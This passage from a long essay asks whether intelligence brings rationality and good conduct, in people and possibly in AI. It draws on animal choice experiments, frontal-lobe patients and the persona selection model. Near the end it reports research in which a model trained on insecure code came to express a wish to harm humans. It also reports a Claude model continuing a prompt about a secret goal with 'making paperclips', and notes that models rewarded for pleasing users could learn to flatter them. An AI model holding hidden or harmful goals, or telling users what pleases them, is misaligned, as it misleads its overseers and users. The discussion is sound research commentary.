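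The second is that people care about what things symbolize. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for an identical ring and $100. In a jeweler's shop, she would prefer a ring and $100 to the same ring alone. An observer who recorded only gold and money would think she wanted more in the shop and less at home. A magpie that liked shiny objects would have no reason to treat the two rings differently.

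The third is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking, but wish she preferred not smoking. This wish, which philosophers call a second-order preference, can conflict with her first-order preference for smoking, so she might buy a pack in the morning, throw it away at noon and buy another in the evening. As far as we know, a rat that likes nicotine doesn't wish to stop liking it, so it presses the lever without this conflict.

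One commenter in the online discussion summarized the argument as "humans are irrational in the axiomatic sense partly because they are rational". If so, a more sophisticated mind would not necessarily be closer to a coherent maximizer, because it could get better at pursuing each of its aims while acquiring more aims that conflict.

This is compatible with the small positive correlations among people. Two participants in the Dutch experiment probably cared about much the same things, so the more careful one would tend to be more consistent. A person and a pigeon differ both in how carefully they choose and in how many things they care about.

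### How consistent are animals really?

The evidence that animals choose consistently is weaker than the contrast suggests. In experiments by the economist John Kagel and his colleagues, summarized by Harbaugh and colleagues, rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. An animal's income was the number of presses it could make, and the amount of food it got per press set the price.

Suppose a rat has six lever presses, each of which delivers a portion of food or drink, and it takes three portions of each. The experimenter then requires two presses for each portion of food and gives the rat nine presses, so that it could still have three of each. If it now takes four portions of food and one of drink, its choices are inconsistent, because it could have had that combination for five presses before and chose three of each instead. A consistent rat won't take more food after this change, and one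 that can easily substitute drink for food will take less.

In the real experiments, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons cut back on a good after a change like this. But the invented rat has only five ways to use up its nine presses, and three of them involve less food than before, so a rat choosing at random would pass 60% of the time. Harbaugh and colleagues call such tests "much less rigorous" than those for humans, who have to keep 11 or 25 choices consistent with one another.

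Another famous comparison, between people and chimpanzees in the ultimatum game, doesn't test consistency. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007, the proposers nearly always made selfish offers and the responders accepted almost anything above zero. The philosopher Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes this as one of the findings that influenced Stanovich.

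The chimpanzees were better at maximizing food, but a person who rejects $1 out of $10 breaks no axiom. She may value punishing a greedy stranger more than $1. People can also be very consistent when they weigh their own money against someone else's. When 142 students decided how much money to keep and how much to give away, at eight different exchange rates, only 9% broke GARP. By comparison, 35% of undergraduates broke it with chips and juice, although that test involved more choices.

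### Three meanings of "rational"

Zilhão mainly objects that the dispute conflates three properties, which the biologist Alex Kacelnik had separated in 2006. *Psychological* rationality is having beliefs and desires that fit together in the right way. *Economic* rationality is having consistent preferences and maximizing utility, which GARP partly tests. *Biological* rationality is maximizing fitness, or roughly, getting one's genes into later generations.

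Zilhão reads Stanovich as assuming that natural selection makes animals biologically rational, and that they are then economically rational unless something interferes, as complicated human psychology does. Zilhão denies that economic rationality follows so easily from biological rationality.

Choices that look inconsistent can serve a single goal, as in the case of a hypothetical bird trying to survive the night. Each afternoon it can feed at a safe patch that always yields 5 units of food, or at a risky one that yields 12 units half the time and otherwise nothing. If it needs 5 more units, it should choose the safe patch, which guarantees survival. If it needs 8, it will certainly die if it feeds at the safe patch, but has an even chance of surviving at the risky one. A bird perfectly shaped by natural selection would therefore switch between patches as its needs changed, and an observer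 who recorded only which patch it chose would conclude that it had no stable preference.

Zilhão reports that researchers have found inconsistent preferences in real animals too, and that biologists can plausibly explain how these could improve fitness. He cites Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), who traced apparent inconsistencies to the animals' state when they chose, and Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), who argued that an animal maximizing its fitness could have intransitive preferences.

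We could make the bird's choices consistent again by including its hunger in the description of each one. Zilhão notes that some of the same biologists have done something similar, but he warns against doing it every time, since any behavior would then count as consistent, even the wind-up toy's. Including the bird's hunger would also weaken Stanovich's comparison, because we should then include the guest's manners in the description of his choices too.

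Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees "don't do better than humans in terms of rational agency", but this goes further than his evidence. A few well-documented violations show that a simple mind doesn't guarantee consistency, but Stanovich claimed only that animals are *largely* consistent, and Zilhão doesn't count how often they fail. Settling the matter would require giving people and animals equally difficult tests. For now, the animal evidence gives pessimists little reason to expect more intelligent species to be more consistent, but it doesn't establish that they are less so.

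### When is a violation a failure?

The guest with the cake wanted a decent slice without seeming greedy, and he got one both times. The widow also has what she wants. Their choices look contradictory only because an observer left out something they care about.

The smoker, by contrast, paid for two packs, threw one away and still smoked. Whether she would rather be a contented smoker or a non-smoker, she could have done better for less money. Her values may be richer than a rat's, but like the adviser with the circular preferences, she is losing something she cares about.

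Any inconsistency could be excused by inventing a subtle value behind it, so a reasonable check is whether the supposed value predicts other choices. If the guest cares about not looking greedy, he should also avoid the largest steak in company, and he should take the biggest slice when nobody is watching. If good manners explain only the one choice that needed an excuse, they are probably not the explanation. The same test applies to the shopper who bought more coffee when coffee was expensive and more tea when tea was. Unless she can point to another habit that this fits, she probably just wasn't paying attention.

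The smoker could become consistent by giving up either preference. The second-order preference is probably the wiser one for smoking, but that isn't always true. The online post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a warning that ideas people have picked up from others can harm them and corrupt even their higher-order judgments. It compares revising one's values to repairing a boat at sea, when the sailor has to stand on some planks while replacing others and may be standing on a rotten one. For example, a man in a cult may love his family and wish that he didn't. If he gets his wish, his choices will fit a single ranking, but he will be worse off.

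## Does intelligence bring wisdom or moral conduct in people?

The optimists' inference holds only if intelligence improves people's aims and the way they treat others, as well as their consistency. The man in the cult could be highly intelligent, rank all his options with perfect consistency and still want the wrong things.

### Reasoning wisely about conflicts

Wisdom is harder to score than a puzzle about base rates, because there are no agreed correct answers. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues therefore score how people reason instead of what they conclude. In a study published in 2010, they asked a cross-section of American adults to read about conflicts between groups or individuals and predict how each would unfold. People scored well if they considered the perspectives of everyone involved, looked for compromises and admitted what they did not know.

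Older people scored higher on wise reasoning than younger people, although they scored lower on tests of fluid intelligence, the part of intelligence used to solve unfamiliar problems. But the study compared people of different ages at one point in time, so some of the difference may come from differences between generations rather than from aging.

*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* reviews evidence that wise reasoning has its own benefits for well-being. In one of Grossmann's studies, wiser reasoners were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, whereas intelligence was unrelated to well-being. Wise reasoning generally correlates only weakly with intelligence. This may be partly because raters have to judge free-form answers, which makes the scores noisy, but noise would not explain why the two change so differently with age.

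Wisdom also varies within a single person. Grossmann and the psychologist Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had cheated. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's relationship than about their own. The researchers called this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. A person's IQ is the same in both situations, so something else must determine whether they use the wisdom they have.

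These studies measure how people talk about conflicts. Someone could talk wisely about a family quarrel and still behave badly in one, so we also need evidence about what people do.

### Crime and three ways to explain good conduct

People with higher IQs commit fewer crimes on average. In 1981 the psychologist Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues reported a correlation of −.19 between IQ and the number of juvenile offenses in a large Danish sample, which means IQ accounted for less than 4% of the variation in offending. Moffitt later found, in a study of New Zealand teenagers, that those who admitted to offenses unknown to the police also had lower IQs than those who had not offended. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise simply because clever offenders avoid getting caught.

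Even a reliable correlation between intelligence and good conduct could have quite different causes. Imagine a bright teenager who walks past an unlocked car with the keys inside and leaves it alone:

- *Better judgment.* She thinks about what losing the car would do to its owner, and sees that a joyride isn't worth it.
- *Better circumstances.* Her family has a car, her friends don't steal and she has somewhere to be.
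- *Self-interest.* She has noticed the camera across the street, and a conviction would cost her a place at university.

Of the three explanations for why she leaves the car alone, only better judgment would directly support the optimistic inference. If the reason is where she grew up, we couldn't expect the same of her had she grown up somewhere rougher. If the reason is the camera, we couldn't expect it when the camera is broken. Even her better judgment depends on her caring about the owner, and intelligence may have helped her act on that concern without producing it.

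The Danish correlation weakened only to −.17 when the researchers controlled for social class, so growing up richer doesn't explain much of it. But class is a crude measure of circumstances. A child who finds schoolwork easy gets praise from teachers, ambitious friends and better job prospects, all of which can keep a teenager out of trouble. Because these advantages partly result from intelligence, they are hard to separate from it statistically. They also give intelligent people more to lose, so we would expect the same correlation if they were acting out of self-interest.

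Psychopathic traits come closer to measuring whether someone cares about other people. They include a lack of empathy and remorse, and a tendency to manipulate others and break rules. If intelligence made people care, highly intelligent people should have far fewer of these traits. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that the association between intelligence and psychopathy is generally weak. It also reports that later research has not supported Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy and believed that psychopaths were usually cleverer than the average person.

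A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found an average correlation of −.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. The optimists would expect a negative correlation, but this one accounts for about half a percent of the variation. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness, but slightly higher on the interpersonal side, which includes superficial charm and manipulation.

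Individual studies can easily miss links this small. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* tested about 60 offenders and found that scores on a short reasoning test correlated at .12 to .19 with egocentricity, callousness and antisocial behavior. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but a sample of that size is also too small to distinguish −.07 from zero. The meta-analysis is better evidence, and it suggests that IQ is almost no help in predicting whether someone is a psychopath.

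### When cooperation pays

Economists can control people's circumstances better than criminologists can. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had each group play games for money. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The researchers also formed groups that differed in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and trust, but its effect on cooperation soon faded.

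The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these invented payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $4 | You get $1 |
| You defect | You get $5 | You get $2 |

In a single round, you earn a dollar more by defecting, whatever your partner does. But suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × $4 = $16. If you always defect, you can expect $5 in the first round and $2 in each of the other three, or $11. A selfish player who thinks ahead should therefore cooperate. If the chance of another round were only 10%, the same player should defect, because defecting would earn about $5.22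 and cooperating about $4.44.

Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss, as they do in this game. We would expect this if the more intelligent players were better at seeing where their interests lay. The result doesn't prove that they were selfish, since a kind player would cooperate in this game too, but it could have occurred without any difference in kindness.

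A follow-up experiment makes it seem less likely that intelligence increases goodwill in general. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told some players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. The researchers also used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to do something together but disagree about what, like a couple choosing between a concert and a football match. When the two options were not very unequal, players who knew they were more intelligent than their partners tried to force the outcome they preferred, and the pairs coordinated less well.

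Cooperation out of self-interest is still valuable, and much decent behavior in ordinary life probably depends on it. But it lasts only as long as the other side can reward cooperation or punish defection. An optimist who expects a superintelligence to treat us well even when we can do neither has to assume that it would have some other motive.

### Seeing what will happen

Intelligence has a clearer benefit in forecasting, a part of good judgment that researchers can score against events. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years in a forecasting tournament on world politics.

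Researchers score forecasts like these with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting until the end of the year, the penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it collapses. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way. People therefore do well by being as confident as their evidence justifies.

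Cognitive ability predicted accuracy. The correlation with scores on a pattern-completion test was only a little over .2, though it would probably have been higher if the participants had not been above average in intelligence. The exercise had few of the weaknesses of laboratory puzzles. The questions had no tempting trick answer, the participants had to find their own information, and their answers were judged against what actually happened.

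Intelligence was still only one factor. The best forecasters also knew more about politics, were more open-minded, had training in reasoning about probability and worked in teams that shared information. They treated forecasting as a skill that needed practice and followed the news constantly. How often people updated their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than their intelligence did.

This is good evidence that intelligence improves beliefs about what will happen. The optimistic inference also depends on good decisions about what to aim for, which the tournament did not test. An accurate forecast that a ceasefire will collapse is as useful to an arms dealer as it is to an aid agency moving civilians to safety.

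### Damage that spares intelligence

The ventromedial frontal cortex is the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, roughly behind the forehead and above the eyes. Damage there can severely impair a person's practical judgment while barely affecting their test scores. The most famous modern case is a patient known as EVR, whom the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985.

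EVR was a successful accountant with a reputation for prudence. At 35, he had surgery to remove a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. According to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006), he returned to work after three months but soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a coworker who had been fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him for lateness and disorganization. His wife of many years left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. When he wanted to eat out, he might spend hours driving along one street trying to choose a restaurant.

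Yet EVR scored normally or better on virtually every standard test of intelligence, language, attention and planning, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. His case avoids a problem with the studies of crime because it compares a man with his earlier self, so differences in upbringing or education can't explain the change. One patient could be an exception, but studies of larger groups have found similar changes, including poor decisions, socially inappropriate behavior and a lack of insight.

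EVR still knew how people ought to behave. When Damasio and Jeffrey Saver tested him on hypothetical social and moral problems, he did as well as healthy people. Like Dung's professor of moral philosophy, he could give good answers without following them, although EVR's failures were more often reckless than cruel.

Damage in childhood may do more harm than this. Two people who suffered frontal damage early in life stopped developing socially and morally at an immature stage, and they also had trouble with complex reasoning. This fits Railton's proposal that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, and it gives the optimists some support. But two cases can't establish the proposal, and the injuries may have affected both kinds of learning separately.

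Schneider and Koenigs suggest that standard tests missed EVR's problem because they are highly structured. Researchers therefore designed looser tests, in which people had to complete a list of errands in a shopping center, plan their finances, or search for an apartment. Patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people, partly because they came up with fewer workable options. Someone planning their finances has to decide what the problem is, whereas someone taking an IQ test is given the problem and often the possible answers.

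Damasio's group developed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, that produces the same failure on a small scale. Over ten cards, two of the decks pay $100 per card in play money but take $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 per card and take $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with smaller rewards and start to sweat slightly more before choosing from a bad deck. The patients keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat more beforehand.

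Damasio's group concluded that the patients lacked an emotional warning about the future. But the bad decks seem better at first, so the game also tests how quickly someone can abandon a choice they had come to prefer. These patients struggle with that even in simpler experiments. Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also lower scores on the task.

Another experiment separates knowing from choosing more clearly. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients ate a food until they had had enough of it. They then rated its appeal as healthy people would, but kept choosing the action that earned more of it. They knew how much they liked the food by then, but that knowledge no longer guided what they did, so a mistaken belief about its value doesn't explain their choices.

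### Inconsistent or just changeable?

EVR's trouble with restaurants suggests that frontal damage could make people's preferences incoherent. *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) tested this with GARP, the rule that the inconsistent shopper broke. When choosing among real foods, people with ventromedial damage were more likely to break the rule than people without it. Earlier research had found that such patients also made more circular choices.

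But someone can make circular choices without having circular preferences. Suppose you slightly prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but your tastes waver from hour to hour. You might pick juice over tea one afternoon, which would make your preferences seem circular. To tell wavering from real circularity, researchers have to offer the same choice many times.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, did this with 13 ventromedial patients, 10 people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and saw some of the pairs 15 times. If a person's preferences waver but always form a consistent ranking at any given moment, then for any three items their choices must satisfy this inequality:

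P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time has to pick A over C at least 80% of the time to satisfy the inequality. Someone with truly circular preferences might pick A over C only 10% of the time, which would make the left side 1.7. For five items, only 5% of all possible patterns of choice satisfy every inequality of this kind, so a person is unlikely to satisfy them all by luck.

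None of the patients with ventromedial damage significantly violated the inequalities in any category. A few healthy people did, mostly when choosing between gambles. The patients were more changeable, though. Among pairs seen only once, 9.93% of the patients' choices went against their own overall ranking, compared with 5.71% for healthy people. This difference was barely statistically significant, and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes had a similar rate, 9.09%. In a separate analysis of repeated choices and response times, only the ventromedial group showed extra variability.

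Camille's patients may therefore have broken GARP because their preferences fluctuated, although GARP alone can't confirm this. This explanation may make little practical difference to someone like EVR. A man who wants a partnership in the morning and a steady job in the afternoon can lose his savings even if each preference makes sense at the time.

### Can the same damage make people more rational?

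Damage to this part of the brain has mixed effects and doesn't simply remove good judgment. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes patients who were more willing than others to endorse pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several people, which might suggest a colder, more calculating mind. Yet in the ultimatum game, the patients were more likely than others to reject unfair offers, giving up money apparently out of anger. Some of the contrast may be because the trolley question was hypothetical and the money was real.

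A patient known as MJ is a more striking exception. He had damage on both sides of the ventromedial cortex from an assault 29 years earlier. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) had him choose repeatedly between two colored squares and then bet on his choice. Each square had a 30% or 70% chance of winning, which changed about every 12 turns. MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy people or the 16 patients with damage on one side. The healthy people averaged about £14.

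MJ was much better than the healthy players at betting high when he was likely to win, though he was not significantly better at picking winning squares. The healthy players let their previous bet influence the next one, even if they had switched squares. They also bet less when the square they had rejected was nearly as good as the one they had picked. This was a mistake, because only the chosen square affected whether they won. For example, if two squares each have a 70% chance of winning, a large bet on either makes sense, even though it is hard to choose between them.

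By the standard of the game, MJ was therefore more rational than people without brain damage. Outside the game, he had kept a job for years, but he seemed to have less empathy than before his injury. He could lose his temper for an hour over very little, then wonder why his partner was upset. In a restaurant, he could take more than half an hour to choose from the menu. MJ is only one man, and talents he had before his injury may partly explain his success in the game. Manohar and colleagues suggest that the damaged area normally brings context into decisions, which is a handicap when the context is irrelevant. For example, the square a player has just rejected should not affect the next bet, but remembering lunch may help a diner choose a main course.

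## Can evidence about people tell us anything about machines?

MJ bets well and struggles for a long time over menus because of something in his brain that no computer could share. Much of what psychologists know about judgment also depends on facts about human beings. How much this matters depends on what someone is trying to prove with the human evidence.

### One exception or a general trend

If an optimist claims that intelligence guarantees good judgment in every mind, EVR is a counterexample, because his test scores survived the frontal damage that impaired his judgment. He was unlike a machine, and unlike most people, but he still refutes the claim, just as 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd despite being an unusual prime. This kind of argument is called an existence proof, because it uses an example to show that something is possible.

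The optimist could reply that good judgment becomes certain only above some level of intelligence that no human has reached. Human cases can neither refute nor support that version, which is awkward for optimists who, like Aaronson, base their hopes on what learning does for people. The optimist could also deny that EVR was truly intelligent, but that would only make it true by definition that intelligence brings good judgment.

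People are also counterexamples to some more pessimistic claims. Intelligence and power over weaker creatures don't rule out concern for them, since some very intelligent people refuse to eat meat because they care about animals, which can neither reward nor punish them.

An existence proof doesn't show how common a combination is. To estimate that, we might extrapolate from the human correlations and argue that if more intelligent people tend to be more rational, more capable machines will be too. This argument works only if raising capability itself improves rationality, and if the correlation continues far beyond the human range and holds for systems that developed very differently from people.

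### What the correlations would predict

Before asking whether the trend carries over, we should see what it would predict for people. Assume that intelligence and rationality have a joint normal distribution. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that people with the same intelligence have rationality scores that form a narrower bell curve around a point on a straight line. If we measure both traits in standard deviations from the average, then for a correlation r:

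Expected rationality = r × intelligence

Spread around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

About 1 person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher, and 145 is 3 standard deviations above average. If intelligence and rationality correlate at .54, as Burgoyne's two latent factors do, people with an IQ of 145 should average 0.54 × 3 = 1.62 standard deviations above the population mean in rationality. Their scores would vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.84, so the population mean would be 1.62 / 0.84 = 1.92 of those standard deviations below it. If their scores are normally distributed, about 3% of them would be less rational than the average person.

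The table repeats the calculation for .20, the low end of the range for single puzzles, and for .695, the figure for Stanovich's comprehensive test. These shares are all calculated from the assumed distribution, and nobody has measured them in people with an IQ of 145.

| Correlation | Expected rationality, in standard deviations above average | Share below average in rationality | Share at least 3 standard deviations above average in rationality |
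|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 0.60 | 27% | 0.7% |
| .54 | 1.62 | 3% | 5% |
| .695 | 2.09 | 0.2% | 10% |

The 27% is probably too high, because noisy puzzles and restriction of range make the .20 correlation too low. But even with the highest correlation, only a tenth of these people would be as exceptional in rationality as they are in intelligence. If the trend did carry over to machines, we should expect them to exceed people in rationality, but by less than they exceed people in capability.

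The traits that matter most to the two inferences are more weakly linked to intelligence. In the Dutch experiment, consistency of choice had a correlation of only .193 with reflection-test scores, so the first row is the better guide to consistency. Psychopathy had an average correlation of −.07 with intelligence. By the same arithmetic, about 42% of people with an IQ of 145 would have more psychopathic traits than average, compared with 50% of all people.

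### Why the percentages don't carry over

A correlation across people may not predict what happens when one individual changes. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but if you tell one typist to speed up, she will make more mistakes. Similarly, intelligent people may reason better partly because they have spent longer in school, where they learned about probability. A company that makes its model better at chemistry has not necessarily given it whatever makes intelligent people more rational.

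A superintelligence would also be far outside the range in which anyone has measured the correlation. Among eight billion people on a perfect bell curve, the most intelligent would be a little over 6 standard deviations above average. If we nevertheless enter 20 standard deviations into the formula, even a correlation of .20 puts expected rationality 4 standard deviations above average, and the chance of below-average rationality is about 1 in 45,000. Any positive correlation, however weak, will produce near-certainty if we extrapolate far enough. The formula would therefore make both inferences look safe, but only because we assumed that the relationship stays linear at every level of intelligence.

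Trends like this can level off. In the experiment with chips and juice, inconsistent choices fell by about half between the ages of 7 and 11. They would have disappeared by about age 15 if the decline had continued in a straight line, but the undergraduates were barely more consistent than the 11-year-olds.

It is also unclear what a 3% share would mean for a machine. If IQ and rationality have a correlation of .54, about 27 of 1,000 bank advisers with an IQ of 145 would be below average in rationality, and their colleagues could correct them. An AI company, however, can train one model and run many copies of it, all with the same weaknesses. If 3% of possible models reasoned poorly, the company would run a 3% risk that all its copies did.

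Finally, machines acquire their abilities differently from people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we can understand an intelligent system by looking at the problems it developed to solve. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. Knowing only how memory varies among those jays would give a biologist little basis for predicting how well the nutcracker remembers.

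*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many characteristic human abilities to limits on time, computation and communication. For instance, we learn quickly from little data because life is short, and we hand knowledge down because we can't copy it directly from one brain to another. A language model, by contrast, is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and copying everything it has learned takes minutes.

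These differences affect some human failings more than others. People take mental shortcuts partly to save effort, and *Less is More* (2025) attributes the small capacity of human working memory to the brain's tight energy budget, which current AI doesn't have. More computing power might therefore remove the need for such shortcuts, although a model could still copy them from people. Other failings, such as mishandling a base rate, often come from missing knowledge, which training can supply. In myside bias, people often defend an opinion to protect their identity or their standing in a group. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) mentions the idea that favoring one's own group helped small bands of hunter-gatherers survive. A model doesn't depend on a group in this way, but it could learn partisanship from partisan writing, or learn to take its user's side if training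 rewards it for pleasing people. Greater capability might then make it better at persuading others of partisan views.

### The case for using people as a guide

Evidence about people might still apply to AI systems that learned from people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that systems can absorb human biases when they learn statistically from human data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work on Anthropic's AI model Claude, develop a much more ambitious version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*.

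Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. To do this well for a story or a forum argument, it has to model what the people in it believe and want. Marks and colleagues think the model therefore learns to simulate a wide range of characters. In post-training, the company rewards helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. This selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. Users mostly deal with this character, so its personality largely determines how the AI behaves.

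The theory explains some puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to respond to ordinary requests with computer code that had security holes, it also began to express a wish to harm humans, though nothing in the code mentioned harming anyone. A person who secretly puts security holes in someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples made a malicious Assistant more plausible. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the same answers no longer had this effect, because they were now consistent with being helpful. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

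If this theory is right, it partly answers the objection about the typist. A model that can play many characters contains something like a population, and training selects from it. Training that favors one trait also tends to bring out the traits that accompany it in that population, so a correlation found across people can affect how a single model turns out. This gives optimists a mechanism they otherwise lack, because training a model to reason like a thoughtful expert could also give it some of that expert's decency.

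But the population consists of characters in text, who differ from the people psychologists test. Myers and Everett found that people expect intelligent characters to be more moral, so their writing may link intelligence and morality more strongly than real life does. Fiction also has many evil geniuses. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, it came from stories about AI, since models learn how an AI might behave partly from texts such as Bostrom's thought experiment.

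Another argument for studying people doesn't depend on how language models work. Humans are the only generally intelligent creatures that researchers have studied at length, and some of us come to care about strangers, children and animals. If researchers understood how human development produces that concern, they might be able to produce it in a machine, even one much more powerful than a person. No bird can lift a ton, but engineers who understand how a wing produces lift can build an aircraft that does. The correlations between IQ and conduct are more like a list of birds' wingspans and loads, which would have been a much poorer guide for those engineers.

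Mitchell bases her doubts about "pure rationality" on research into embodied cognition, the view that even abstract thought depends on the body, perception and emotion. On this view, our emotions and the "irrational" biases of social life help make intelligence possible. If she is right, no machine could become very intelligent without acquiring all of these, so human dissociations would be a poor guide to how far machines could be rational in one respect and senseless in another.

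Mitchell's argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe modern AI systems as able to solve expert-level problems while failing in unintuitive ways. These systems have no bodies, so at least some of the abilities we associate with high intelligence don't require one. Mitchell could reply that solving expert problems is not the same as general intelligence. That may be right, but a system without general intelligence in her sense could still be capable enough to do a great deal of good or harm.

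### The case against

Like Marks and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues begin with next-word prediction, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that language models are "a distinct type of system" and that we shouldn't evaluate them as if they were people. A test designed for humans will detect the abilities that models share with us but may miss weaknesses that no human has.

Researchers looked for weaknesses in GPT-4 by giving it simple tasks whose correct answers were unlikely pieces of text. One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the common formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328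 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't use these scores to judge what current systems can do. But they show why we can't simply apply human correlations to a machine. We would expect a person who can do the first sum to manage the second. An IQ score is informative because human abilities go together in this way. If a machine's abilities don't, we learn little from a score 3 standard deviations above the human average except how well the machine does on that test. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* questions the assumption that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks meant for humans.

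Marks and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes, citing models that claim 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscount the letters in "strawberry". They explain these errors by comparing the model to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. Similarly, a model may be trying to portray a competent Assistant but lack the ability to do it properly.

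This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behavior counts in its favor and much of the inhuman behavior counts as the model's bad acting. It also limits what we can infer from people. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to have human-like intentions, but the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out. So evidence about people might help us predict an AI's motives but be of little use for predicting when it will make mistakes.

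Even the motives may not have the same effects in a machine, because people behave well partly because of their circumstances. The teenager who left the unlocked car alone may have been thinking of the camera and her university place. Voudouris and colleagues observe that the social norms and institutions people have built up still do not constrain AI systems. If people with higher IQs stay out of trouble partly because they have more to lose, greater intelligence alone would not give a machine with no career or reputation the same reason to behave well.

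Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, objects that models don't learn to think as people do, even from the same material. In his account, many human habits of thought are tools that each generation picks up from others through social life, and they can look irrational now because they suited earlier conditions. Models instead extract statistical patterns from what people wrote, and developers optimize the models against benchmarks. But Sacco doesn't rule out that those patterns include the same habits. A model trained on millions of people's arguments may have learned much about how to argue, even if it learned differently from people.

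How far the human evidence applies may therefore depend on where a model's extra capability comes from. Marks and colleagues note that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, with no human games to copy. Any goal-directed behavior those programs have can't come from human characters. Language models begin with human text, but companies increasingly add trial-and-error training, and the evidence on how much this changes the models is mixed. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In another, small models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles, apparently from scratch.

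Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could produce aims that don't belong to any character. They did not find that their theory became a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when companies expanded post-training substantially. But they think it could become much less useful in future. The theory would be hardest to rely on for a superintelligence, since the only superintelligent characters in human writing are fictional.

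## Do more capable AI models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers can test part of the pessimistic inference directly on language models. If that inference is right, the choices of more capable models should fit a single ranking of outcomes more closely. Models are convenient subjects because they can answer hundreds of thousands of questions without fatigue.

### How to fit a utility scale to a model

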